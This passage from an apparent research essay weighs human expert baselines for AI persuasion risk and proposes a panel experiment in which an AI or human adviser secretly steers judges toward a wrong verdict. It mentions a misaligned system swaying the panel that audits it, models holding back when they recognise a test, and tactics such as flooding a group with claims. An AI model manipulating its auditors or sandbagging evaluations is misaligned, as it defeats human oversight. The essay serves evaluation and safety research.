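For panels, the narrower meaning is usually the relevant one. Members of a jury or a safety panel have a duty to listen to arguments that voters could scroll past. An AI that presents evidence, chairs the discussion or sits among them already has the audience that campaign chatbots failed to get. The lack of visible AI influence on elections is therefore weak evidence that panels are safe. It is more reassuring where a manipulator must first get invited onto the panel, or earn its members' trust over months of working together. A well-connected professional probably still has the advantage in those cases, and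 a one-hour test among strangers would not detect it.

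## What a human ceiling says about AI uplift

The uplift a manipulator gets from AI depends on what they could have achieved without it. A model that would make an amateur far more effective may add little for someone who already employs a well-connected lobbyist, so the same test result can mean anything from no uplift to large uplift, depending on the actor. A human ceiling matters most for actors who could have hired someone close to that level.

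### Effect, advantage and uplift

Let *C* be a task's average result in the control condition, *L* the average with lay persuaders, *X* with experts and *A* with AI. The result could be a shift in opinion, or the share of panels that reach the manipulator's verdict. The values below come from the one-to-one experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, counting the uncoached debaters as the experts.

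| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect over control | *A* − *C* | 12.9 points |
| Advantage over lay persuaders | *A* − *L* | 8.2 points |
| Advantage over experts | *A* − *X* | 4.6 points |
| Uplift for a particular actor | *W* − *B* | Depends on the actor |

*W* is the best result the actor can get when AI is available, whether the AI does all the talking, works with human staff or goes unused. *B* is the best result the same actor can get without AI. Since the actor can always ignore the AI, uplift is never negative for an actor who chooses well.

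Without AI, a lone amateur would do the persuading personally, so *B* is about 4.7 points above control and uplift is about 8.2 points. A state with trained staff might already have people as good as the coached debaters. The AI beat the debaters by 4.1 points in the experiment that tested them, so the state would gain about half as much as the amateur from the same model on the same task. If its staff also know the targets and have earned their trust, the state may gain nothing.

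Even the amateur's 8.2 points is an indirect estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the direct method, which is to give randomly chosen people access to AI and compare their performance with that of people without it. Hackenburg and colleagues instead had the AI talk to people under instructions that researchers had written. An amateur might write worse instructions, or the model might refuse to help.

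The word "uplift" is also used in different ways. According to the same guidelines, researchers at RAND use it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Security Institute defines it in terms of harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends deriving the definition from an explicit risk model. For a panel, that model would specify who wants which verdict and what they would do to get it without AI.

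People also disagree about what "without AI" means now that so many have it. Google measures harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests, for one of its weapons-risk thresholds, a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. AI added 8.2 points to the amateur's 4.7, but if an equally persuasive model is already public, releasing another adds nothing more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing new models only with existing ones, because total risk could then grow rapidly through a series of releases that each looked harmless.

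When the AI is itself the manipulator, the relevant quantity is its effect relative to control, not uplift. If a misaligned system tries to sway the panel that audits it, nobody would have hired a lobbyist to do the same job, so *B* doesn't exist. A human ceiling is still useful as a warning, because a panel's procedures presumably evolved to cope with persuasive people and have never had to withstand an AI above that ceiling.

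### Who gains at each level of skill

Suppose a manipulator's preferred verdict wins in 20% of panels with no manipulator, 25% with an amateur and 55% with an expert. The table gives the uplift per panel for AI systems of three strengths.

| AI's success rate | Uplift for an amateur | Uplift for an organisation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, between lay and expert level | 15 points | 0 |
| 55%, equal to experts | 30 points | 0 |
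| 70%, above experts | 45 points | 15 points |

An AI with persuasive skill between lay and expert level improves an amateur's persuasion. An organisation with experts would keep using them on the panels it cares about most, but could use the AI on panels its experts have no time for. This would let it cover more panels, perhaps at lower cost, but would not improve its best work.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. One threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training, and another concerns help for well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The comparison is limited because persuasive people are much less scarce than these specialists. A rich organisation that wants a skilled negotiator can hire one, so a merely competent AI doesn't remove a major obstacle for it.

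When AI equals the experts, amateurs get expert quality, and organisations that already had it get more of it for less money. In an early example from fraud, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. People clicked on the link in 54% of the emails written by AI, 54% of those written by human experts and 12% of ordinary spam. With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between AI and the experts could be up to about 28 percentage points either way. But if they were equal, a criminal who already had expert help would gain only lower costs and greater scale. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make such fraud up to 50 times more profitable with large audiences, once the attacker has recovered the setup cost.

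Something similar seems to have happened at a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative propaganda* that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted an early OpenAI model in September 2023. They showed 880 Americans articles from before and after the change and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. Other changes at the site may have contributed to the increase, but this evidence suggests that AI helped the site publish more articles without making them more persuasive.

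States could already produce content at scale by paying a large staff. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) describe how 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of their campaign around the 2016 American election. For an actor like that, much of the uplift from AI is lower staff costs.

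An AI that persuades better than human experts helps everyone who uses it, including people who could already hire the best experts. Hackenburg and colleagues expect this to concentrate influence if rich organisations get the strongest models, or if the companies that supply the models decide which positions the models will argue for. If persuasive AI is cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals. On a panel, two opposing advocates using the same model might largely cancel each other out, but a manipulator whose opponents don't know they are in a contest would keep the whole advantage.

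### How good is the best of 100?

Researchers can't test everyone, so they have to estimate a ceiling from the people they did test. Suppose persuaders' true effects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The best of *n* persuaders then has an expected effect of

*μ* + *z* × *σ*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* typically exceeds the mean. Chen and Tyler (1999) give a close approximation, *z* ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*)). Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For 100 people, 0.5264^(1/100) is about 0.9936, and 99.36% of a bell curve lies below a point 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

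The uncoached debaters had a mean effect of 8.3 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.7 for them. The best of 100 such debaters should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, with an effect of 8.3 + 2.5 × 0.7 = 10.1 points. AI averaged 13.9 points in the experiments with debaters, which is 3.8 points above that estimate. Its average across all three attitude experiments was 12.9, which is 2.8 points above it.

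The result depends heavily on the standard deviation, and 0.7 is only a fallback figure pooled from all the groups. The next table shows the expected best effect if the true standard deviation is two or three times as large.

| Standard deviation | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 10.1 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 1.4 points | 11.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| 2.1 points | 13.6 | 15.0 | 16.3 |

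At 0.7, even the best of 10,000 debaters of this standard (if so many exist) would not match the AI. At 2.1, the best of 100 would come close and the best of 1,000 would beat it.

It's hard to tell which row is right, because luck hides most of the differences between persuaders. If individual conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, luck alone gives the average of 18 conversations a variance of 20²/18, or about 22. A true standard deviation of 0.7 between persuaders adds only 0.7², or about 0.5. With 56 debaters, the measured variance would typically be off by about 4 in either direction, so a true standard deviation of 2, which adds 4, could easily go unnoticed. The mathematics blogger Cook points out that the expected range of a sample from a bell curve is twice the expected distance from the mean to the maximum. With a true standard deviation of 0.7, the best and worst of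 100 elite debaters would therefore differ by only about 3.5 points, which would be a surprisingly narrow range of talent.

Luck also makes the top scorer's average a bad estimate of the ceiling. On the same assumptions, the highest raw average among 100 debaters would be about 20 points, well above the AI, but that person's true effect would probably be about 8.6, barely better than the average debater's. If a persuasion test with a few conversations per person counted only the best human attempt, as *TasteVal* does, the result would mostly reflect luck.

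A manipulator has the same difficulty identifying the best debater. The best of 100 debaters may be worth 10.1 points, but someone who picks the winner of 100 short trials should expect about 8.6. Using the theoretical ceiling can therefore overstate *B*, the best alternative an actor can actually get, and so understate uplift.

The bell curve is also an assumption. A few people might be far more persuasive than a curve fitted to debaters would predict, and Linch's examples of the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face discussion, are people of that kind. The figures also cover only one task, typed conversations with strangers about ten British policies, so they can't be converted into a ceiling for panels, where the mean and the spread could both be very different.

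### What a conversation costs

The professional canvassers cost £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33 (140 × 14/60). They shifted opinion by 6.9 points, so each point cost just under £5, excluding any time they spent waiting for someone to talk to.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put the computing cost of an AI conversation at about $0.05. But when they used advertisements on Meta's platforms to find people willing to chat, the full cost rose to $3.68. If finding a listener costs £3 for both canvassers and AIs, a conversation costs about £36 with a canvasser and £3 with an AI. That makes the AI about 12 times cheaper, which is a big saving but much smaller than the computing cost alone suggests.

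Chen and colleagues estimate that AI chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for conventional campaigning, but this comparison rests on an assumption that strongly favours AI. In their surveys, chatbots and human-made videos had about the same effect, which was still about 5 percentage points a month later. They asked 12 specialists how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey and used the lowest answer, 1%, but assumed the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the specialists' median answer of 14%, the conventional method would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, making AI the more expensive option.

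Human persuasion can also be easy to scale. Chen and colleagues cite a YouTube estimate that a month-long campaign could show an advertisement to 42 million people. The advertiser pays for the human skill only once, however many people see the advertisement. AI saves the most on tasks that need a new conversation each time, such as a panel discussion.

For a single important panel, the money saved by using AI instead of a human expert makes little difference. At £140 an hour, even a month of an expert's time is a trivial expense to someone who wants a particular verdict on a large contract or an AI system's release. But an hour of expert time on each of 10,000 small committees would cost £1.4 million, while AI would cost only £5,000 even at 50p per committee. Cheap AI therefore mostly increases the risk to the many minor panels that weren't worth paying an expert to manipulate.

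### Is an expert baseline worth having?

One argument for expert baselines is that beating crowd workers would not show that an AI is superhuman at swaying panels, just as beating beginners would not show that a chess program is superhuman at chess. Expert baselines also make scores easier to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes expert performance as often the most informative comparison in its field, and a more stable one than the latest models, provided that developers say exactly what kind of expert they used.

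Testing experts can also show whether skill affects the results of a task. If amateurs capture 30% of panels and proven persuaders capture 31%, verdicts may depend mostly on what members already believed, and an AI's score of 32% would be weak evidence about its ability. The one-to-one task passed this check, since effects ranged from 4.7 points for random laypeople to 9.7 for coached debaters.

Critics reply that this check can also fail because experts are few and researchers may pick the wrong ones. A champion debater who can't build an alliance would make it look as if skill made no difference on a panel task. Supporters can answer that researchers should choose people by their results with real groups, but that leaves even fewer experts to choose from.

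The more serious objection is that a dangerous model can look safe because it loses to experts. In its 2024 safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI noted that o1 "does not outperform top human writers" and rated its persuasion risk as medium, below the high-risk threshold. Chen and colleagues add that this assessment relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought the text was, which is a poor guide to whether it changes minds. But even if persuasion were measured perfectly, using top human writers as the standard would still be a problem, as two hypothetical panel tests show.

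| | No manipulator | Amateur | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 20% captured | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Second test | 20% captured | 30% | 80% | 70% |

The AI in the first test beats the experts, while the AI in the second loses to them. Yet the second AI is much more dangerous in an amateur's hands, because it raises the amateur's success rate by 40 points instead of 10. A rule that flagged an AI only when it beat the experts would flag only the first, less dangerous one.

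Supporters can fairly say that this is a fault in the rule, and that researchers should report all the comparisons. But a model looks riskier when it is compared with weak human participants, so a company that wants to release it has a reason to recruit champions and call the result reassuring. Requiring the company to publish its lay and control results alongside the expert ones would make this harder.

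Critics also argue that risk may depend more on scale than on skill. The Russian-backed website became more productive without becoming more persuasive, and a contest between an AI and a gifted writer would not have detected that change. This objection is weaker for panels. Capturing one safety panel could do a lot of harm, and researchers can't estimate the harm from an attack on thousands until they know how often an attack on one succeeds.

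*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* favours a broad sample of educated adults as its baseline because it aims to describe the full range of human ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares AI with campaign advertisements because AI might replace them. Comparing AI with what it might replace is the best way to measure uplift, but the right baseline then depends on who is using the AI. A state or a large company would probably use it in place of a professional, so experts are the right comparison there, whereas an amateur would use it in place of their own efforts. A test that covers both kinds of user therefore needs lay persuaders as well as experts.

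A win over amateurs is hard to interpret, but a win over well-prepared experts shows that an AI is strong on the task. A loss to experts is uninformative, because the AI could still greatly increase what an amateur can do. Experts are therefore worth recruiting to find out whether AI exceeds human ability, but a loss to them should never count as proof of safety.

### Would AI's lead survive in a group?

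If AI kept its persuasive advantage over people, the effect on verdicts could be large. Among participants who initially opposed the persuader's side, 48% of those who talked to the AI switched to that side, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. If five opposed panel members each had a separate conversation, then voted privately and independently, a majority would switch sides about 46% of the time with the AI and 9% to 22% of the time with a human.

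Members of most panels take turns speaking and answer each other, and it is unknown whether AI would keep its lead in that setting. What follows is conjecture based on the finding that the lead came mainly from volume.

In the one-to-one experiments, each doubling of the number of factual claims went with a roughly constant gain in persuasive effect. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed-down version, which made about 12. If the claims caused the whole difference, each doubling added about 2.6 points.

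A manipulator takes half of the turns in a private chat but only a sixth with a panel of five. This change would cut the AI's claims from 37 to about 12. A human expert's claims would also fall by two-thirds, so the ratio between the two would stay the same. Taking equal turns might therefore do little to reduce the AI's lead. A limit on message length should do more, because it restricts the AI far more than it restricts a person who types slowly.

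People might also catch up with the AI because they have time to write in a group, which they lacked in the one-to-one experiments. An expert in a group chat might have five minutes between turns, enough to write 170 words at the debaters' pace of 34 words a minute. That is more than half of the AI's usual 294.

Making many claims could work against an AI when it faces a group. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, but in a panel, one member can look for errors while another replies. Suppose an AI makes ten false claims and each listener has a 5% chance of recognising any one of them. A single listener has a 40% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a panel of five has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This assumes that members' knowledge is independent and that whoever spots an error speaks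 up. Asch's experiments give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

The AI's ability to produce a lot of text could also help it more in a group than in private. It could answer every member's objection at once, and people it had already convinced could repeat its claims in their own words, which might make the claims seem independently supported. A panel with a long document and little time may stop checking the claims. The AI seems most likely to keep its lead in an open text chat among people who know little about the subject, and least likely where a chair limits how much everyone can say and at least one member knows the evidence well.

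## A panel test with a skilled human arm

The most direct way to test whether AI keeps its lead in a group is to give an AI and a skilled person the same seat on the same kind of panel. Most of the methods already exist, and the design below is one way to combine them.

### One session from start to finish

Five judges, all strangers recruited online, have to choose the best of three sites for a weather station on an invented island. Each site has nine features rated average, good or exceptional, and the best site is the one with the most exceptional features. For each site, all five judges see the same four features, and each judge also sees one that no other judge sees. The task is a larger version of the hidden-profile hiring task that Córdova and colleagues used. Because the island is invented, no judge leaves with a false belief about anything real.

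A sixth participant, the adviser, can write in the group chat but can't vote. In most versions of the session, the adviser's secret goal is to get the panel to choose a particular wrong site, the target. Software picks the target at random for every panel, including panels whose adviser has no secret goal, so the researchers can count how often panels choose it without being steered toward it.

The judges first pass a short test on the rules and privately rate each site from 0 to 100. They discuss the sites by text for 20 minutes and then vote in private. A site that gets at least three votes becomes the verdict. If no site does, the panel has failed to decide. After the adviser leaves, the judges rate the sites again.

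Judges earn a bonus if the verdict is right. It shouldn't depend on unanimity, as the hiring task's bonus did, because that would give a divided panel a reason to hide its disagreement.

Each panel judges only one question, because a panel that judged several and heard the answers in between would partly be learning whom to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. On the last question, it argued against an answer they had confidently got right. Among people who were told the correct answer after each earlier question, 67% gave in if the assistant had been right every time, and 21% if it had been wrong every time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

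### Six kinds of adviser

Chance decides which kind of adviser a panel gets. Each kind defines one arm of the experiment.

| Arm | Adviser | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | Someone who only announces the time left | How often do panels choose the target, or fail to decide, anyway? |
| Scripted confederate | A person who posts the same prepared messages every time | How much does a fixed argument achieve? |
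| Lay persuader | A paid crowd worker, new for each panel | Does AI have more influence than an ordinary advocate? |
| Skilled human | One of 20 people chosen for their results with groups | Does AI do better than skilled people? |
| AI | The model with no limit on speed or length | How much can the model achieve? |
| Limited AI | The same model, held to the skilled humans' typing speed and message length | How much of its success comes from volume? |

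The scripted arm resembles a condition in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which some people saw only one line stating the supposedly correct answer. That line persuaded 17% of them on the last question, while a conversation persuaded 42%. The difference roughly measures what conversation adds to a bare assertion, and a panel test could measure the same thing for a group.

### What has to be equal

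The human advisers and the AI should have the same information, so all of them know every feature of every site, the right answer and the target. The invented island removes most of the AI's advantage in general knowledge, which makes the comparison fairer. But the test may understate what an AI could do on a real subject, where it could draw on far more facts than any person.

*TasteVal* is a good model for how to prepare the experts. Its experts wrote a short literature review before they started, knowing only roughly what problem they would face. They then worked within fixed time and computing budgets, and the same AI system did the coding for everyone, so experts with good ideas weren't held back by slow programming. In a panel test, slow typing could hold experts back in the same way. The limited AI arm partly addresses this, and the experts could also be allowed to paste from notes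 that the researchers had checked for AI-written text.

Effort is harder to equalise, because researchers can easily spend weeks improving an AI's instructions and then give each expert one attempt. It would be fairer to give the experts and the people who write the AI's instructions the same number of practice panels and show them the results of each. Both sides would then stop adjusting their approach, and the real test would use new panels. Without new panels, researchers could mistake luck for improvement. If they tried 30 equally good sets of instructions on ten panels each, and each set had a true success rate of 40%, the best set would typically succeed with about seven of its ten panels.

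All advisers need the same role, the same 20 minutes and the same permission to make false statements. Judges in every arm should also get the same description of the adviser, for example that it may be a person or an AI and may be trying to mislead them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, participants knew whenever an AI was present. Disclosing this is more open, but if only the AI panels were told what their adviser was, the arms would differ in what the judges believed as well as in who advised them.

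Hackenburg and colleagues never asked participants whether their partner was human, because most participants came back for more conversations, which the question might have affected. Panel judges take part only once, so researchers can ask them this question at the end.

Finally, all arms should run at the same hours. Experts aren't available all day, and people who volunteer at midnight may differ from those who volunteer at noon. Hackenburg and colleagues opened their platform for the same four hours each day. A panel test could do the same and assign a panel to an arm only when every kind of adviser is available.

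### Separate scores for capture and division

Suppose the skilled humans capture 40% of their panels and leave another 10% without a verdict, while the AI captures 25% and leaves 25% without a verdict. A single disruption score would be 50% for both, although the humans got the verdict they wanted much more often.

The two goals also conflict, because a panel that can't decide is a failure for an adviser who wants it to choose the target but a success for one who wants to divide it. Testing division therefore requires a second experiment in which advisers have that goal from the start. The researchers would mainly measure the share of panels that reach no verdict and the average gap between the judges' private ratings. Because the question has a right answer, they could also check whether the extra disagreement made verdicts less accurate.

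The second experiment may need different experts. Someone who is good at building support for a proposal isn't necessarily good at preventing agreement, so candidates should try out for each goal separately.

### How many panels

Suppose skilled humans capture 40% of panels and the AI captures 55%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), using a test that would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. The number of panels needed in each arm is

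*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.40 and *p*₂ = 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.15², or about 170 panels.

The formula assumes that every panel's result is independent, which isn't true if 20 experts share the human panels. An expert who captures one panel is probably somewhat more likely than average to capture the next. If results from the same expert have a correlation of only 0.05, the experts' true capture rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.24).

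To allow for this, the human arm's 0.24 must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.05, where *m* is the number of panels per expert. With 170 panels, *m* is 8.5 and the multiplier is 1.375, which raises *n* to about 201. That increases the number of panels per expert, so the calculation has to be repeated. The next result is 208, and *n* settles at about 210. That is 1,050 judges per arm, or 6,300 for all six. The AI arm needs no correction if the conclusion is only about that model with those instructions.

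The number of experts can matter more than the number of panels, especially if the true difference is smaller. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, human persuaders got people to give the wrong answer 35.4% of the time and Claude 45.7%, a gap of only about 10 points.

| Experts sharing the human panels | Panels per arm to tell 40% from 55% | Panels per arm to tell 40% from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 285 | About 6,500 |
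| 20 | 210 | 710 |
| 40 | 185 | 490 |
| No correlation within experts | 170 | 385 |

Running more panels with the same ten experts mostly improves the estimate for those ten people and adds little to the estimate for skilled people in general. With four experts, no number of panels would be enough to distinguish 40% from 55% with 80% power. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much skilled people differ at persuading groups. The debaters seemed to differ little at one-to-one persuasion, but that experiment could easily have missed real differences.

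The panel is the unit of analysis because its five judges produce one verdict. If researchers counted each verdict five times, they might think that 34 panels per arm were enough, since 34 × 5 = 170. With so few panels, a correct analysis would have only about a 24% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 55%. If the researchers also counted each verdict five times in the analysis, they would report a difference about 38% of the time even if the AI and the humans were equally good.

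Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons, so one could easily look significant by chance. The researchers should therefore name the main comparison, AI against skilled humans, in advance. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* divided the 5% significance level between its planned comparisons. With two main comparisons at 2.5% each, the basic figure of 170 would rise to about 206.

Dropouts are a bigger problem for panels than for individuals. Córdova and colleagues discarded 48 groups of three and kept 138, mostly because someone never cast a final vote. If people left at the same rate and independently, almost 40% of five-person panels would lose someone. Discarding those panels would be expensive, and it would also hide part of the effect if an unpleasant adviser had driven people away. Panels that lose a member after the discussion starts should therefore stay in the analysis,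 with three votes still needed for a verdict.

### What it costs and what to drop

If judges earn £12 an hour for a 45-minute session, each arm costs about £9,500 in judges' pay, before bonuses and fees. The skilled arm costs considerably more, because paying 20 experts the debaters' rate of £30 an hour for 23 hours each of research and practice, plus the sessions, would cost about £18,500.

Trying out 60 candidates with five panels each would add about £20,000 to the cost. Five verdicts are weak evidence of talent, so with the same correlation of 0.05, keeping the best 20 candidates would raise the group's average capture rate by only about 5 points. Researchers would have to decide whether that gain is worth 1,500 more judges.

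If money is short, the researchers should cut the scripted confederate first. Another laboratory could easily repeat a script exactly, which would be valuable in a long series of tests, but the result of a single experiment would mostly reflect how good that script was. The researchers should cut the limited AI next. It helps explain a win by the unrestricted AI, so they could run it later if the unrestricted AI wins, alongside some new panels with the unrestricted AI for comparison.

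The lay persuaders are worth keeping if possible, because without them the test can't show how much better AI is than an amateur, or whether skill matters for the task. The other three arms are essential, even though dropping the skilled humans would save the most money.

### Reporting the human baseline

In 2025, Wei and colleagues published recommendations and a checklist for human baselines, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on for its own reporting rules. It cites their advice to set the sample size with a power calculation, watch for bias in recruitment, and give people enough time, suitable tools and a good reason to try hard. It also cites their warning that a shortened or modified human version of a test may not be comparable with the AI version.

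For an expert sample, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers at a minimum to state how many people took part, their area of expertise, and their education or professional experience. A full report also describes how the researchers found them and anything that might have skewed the sample, such as recruiting everyone from one research group. Describing the sample as "twenty expert persuaders" would therefore not be enough. A panel test should report how many candidates tried out, what they did for a living, how the researchers ranked them and how many refused. It should also give the participants' pay, the time they actually spent preparing and a confidence interval for the results.

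A small sample gives an imprecise baseline even when it is well reported. In the standard's invented example of a well-reported baseline, 15 experts score 62% on average, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 72%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to say whether they decided before the test which scores would count as evidence of a dangerous ability. For the panel test, researchers could announce that they will call the AI better than skilled humans only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is above zero. They could also announce that they will treat a lead of 10 points over lay persuaders as a warning, even if the AI loses to the skilled humans.

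The standard isn't meant to be sufficient for experiments that measure how much AI helps people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general scheme for reporting AI tests, fills some of the gaps. Evaluators who follow it run a pilot, calibrate their baselines and report how they protected human participants.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

Judges can consent to being misled even though they can't know exactly who is misleading them. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and that a full explanation would follow. In the debriefing, they explained that each participant's adviser had been an AI instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong. They also listed every question with its correct answer and gave an email address for concerns.

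A panel debriefing should do the same and also explain that the adviser may have caused any argument between members. It has to reach people who leave early too, since they may have left because the session upset them.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that users and moderators objected to a trial on Reddit, apparently the University of Zurich's, only after it had ended. Their complaints included demographic profiling as well as the invented identities. A panel test should forbid its advisers, human or AI, to invent a personal tragedy or use a judge's personal details. It should also exclude health, elections and other subjects on which a false belief could do harm, and allow a moderator to stop a session.

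These limits may affect the human and the AI differently. A ban on personal stories, for example, may weaken a human who is good at telling them more than an AI that relies on many factual claims.

The skilled humans are also participants, and some may dislike being paid to deceive strangers. They should know the goal before they agree, and be free to refuse a session without losing pay they have already earned. They should also know who will see their messages and whether anyone may use those messages to train an AI.

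It is difficult to decide whether to publish the transcripts. Jones and colleagues released all of theirs in anonymised form. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 examples and withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy, because the conversations often contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with their results could help train more persuasive models. The training risk applies strongly to a panel test, which would produce hundreds of group discussions labelled by whether the manipulator won.

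Withholding them makes it harder for others to check the results. Publishing the votes, ratings and analysis code would help. Researchers could also show the material to an independent body that confirms what it contains, an arrangement that *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts for sensitive details.

### How the test could mislead

Comparing the arms can help reveal weak experts. If the skilled humans do no better than the lay persuaders but the AI beats both, the task allows better results, and the experts were either poorly chosen or typed too slowly. The limited AI would help to distinguish between those explanations.

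On a badly chosen question, skilled persuaders may do little better than lay ones. Across the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded people 84% of the time on a final question they had been unsure about. In the third experiment, when people were confident and right, it succeeded in 42% of conversations. If a panel is unsure about its question, almost any adviser might succeed, so an expert's extra skill would be hard to detect. A pilot should therefore look for a question on which lay persuaders sometimes succeed but usually fail.

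A question with a known answer may favour AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions suit the models' dense, informative style better than the political and social questions in most other studies. If so, an AI win on the island task would be weaker evidence about panels that have to weigh values or judge whom to trust. Researchers should also use several versions of the island task, spread evenly across the arms, so that the result doesn't depend on one puzzle.

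Some judges will guess what the experiment is about, especially since the consent form mentions deception. Keeping everyone in the main analysis and reporting the judges' suspicions separately is safer than excluding suspicious panels. A clumsy adviser makes more judges suspicious than a subtle one does, so excluding those panels would remove the clumsy adviser's failures and make that adviser look better.

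Even those reports may be unreliable. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, when the assistant had been consistently wrong, participants noticed its frequent errors but thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as deliberate deception.

The AI may guess the purpose too. *Evaluation Cards* asks evaluators to control for this, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An invented island with an unrealistically tidy list of features could easily reveal the test. A poor result might then mean that the model held back, so researchers should check whether it does equally badly when the materials look more like a real committee's papers.
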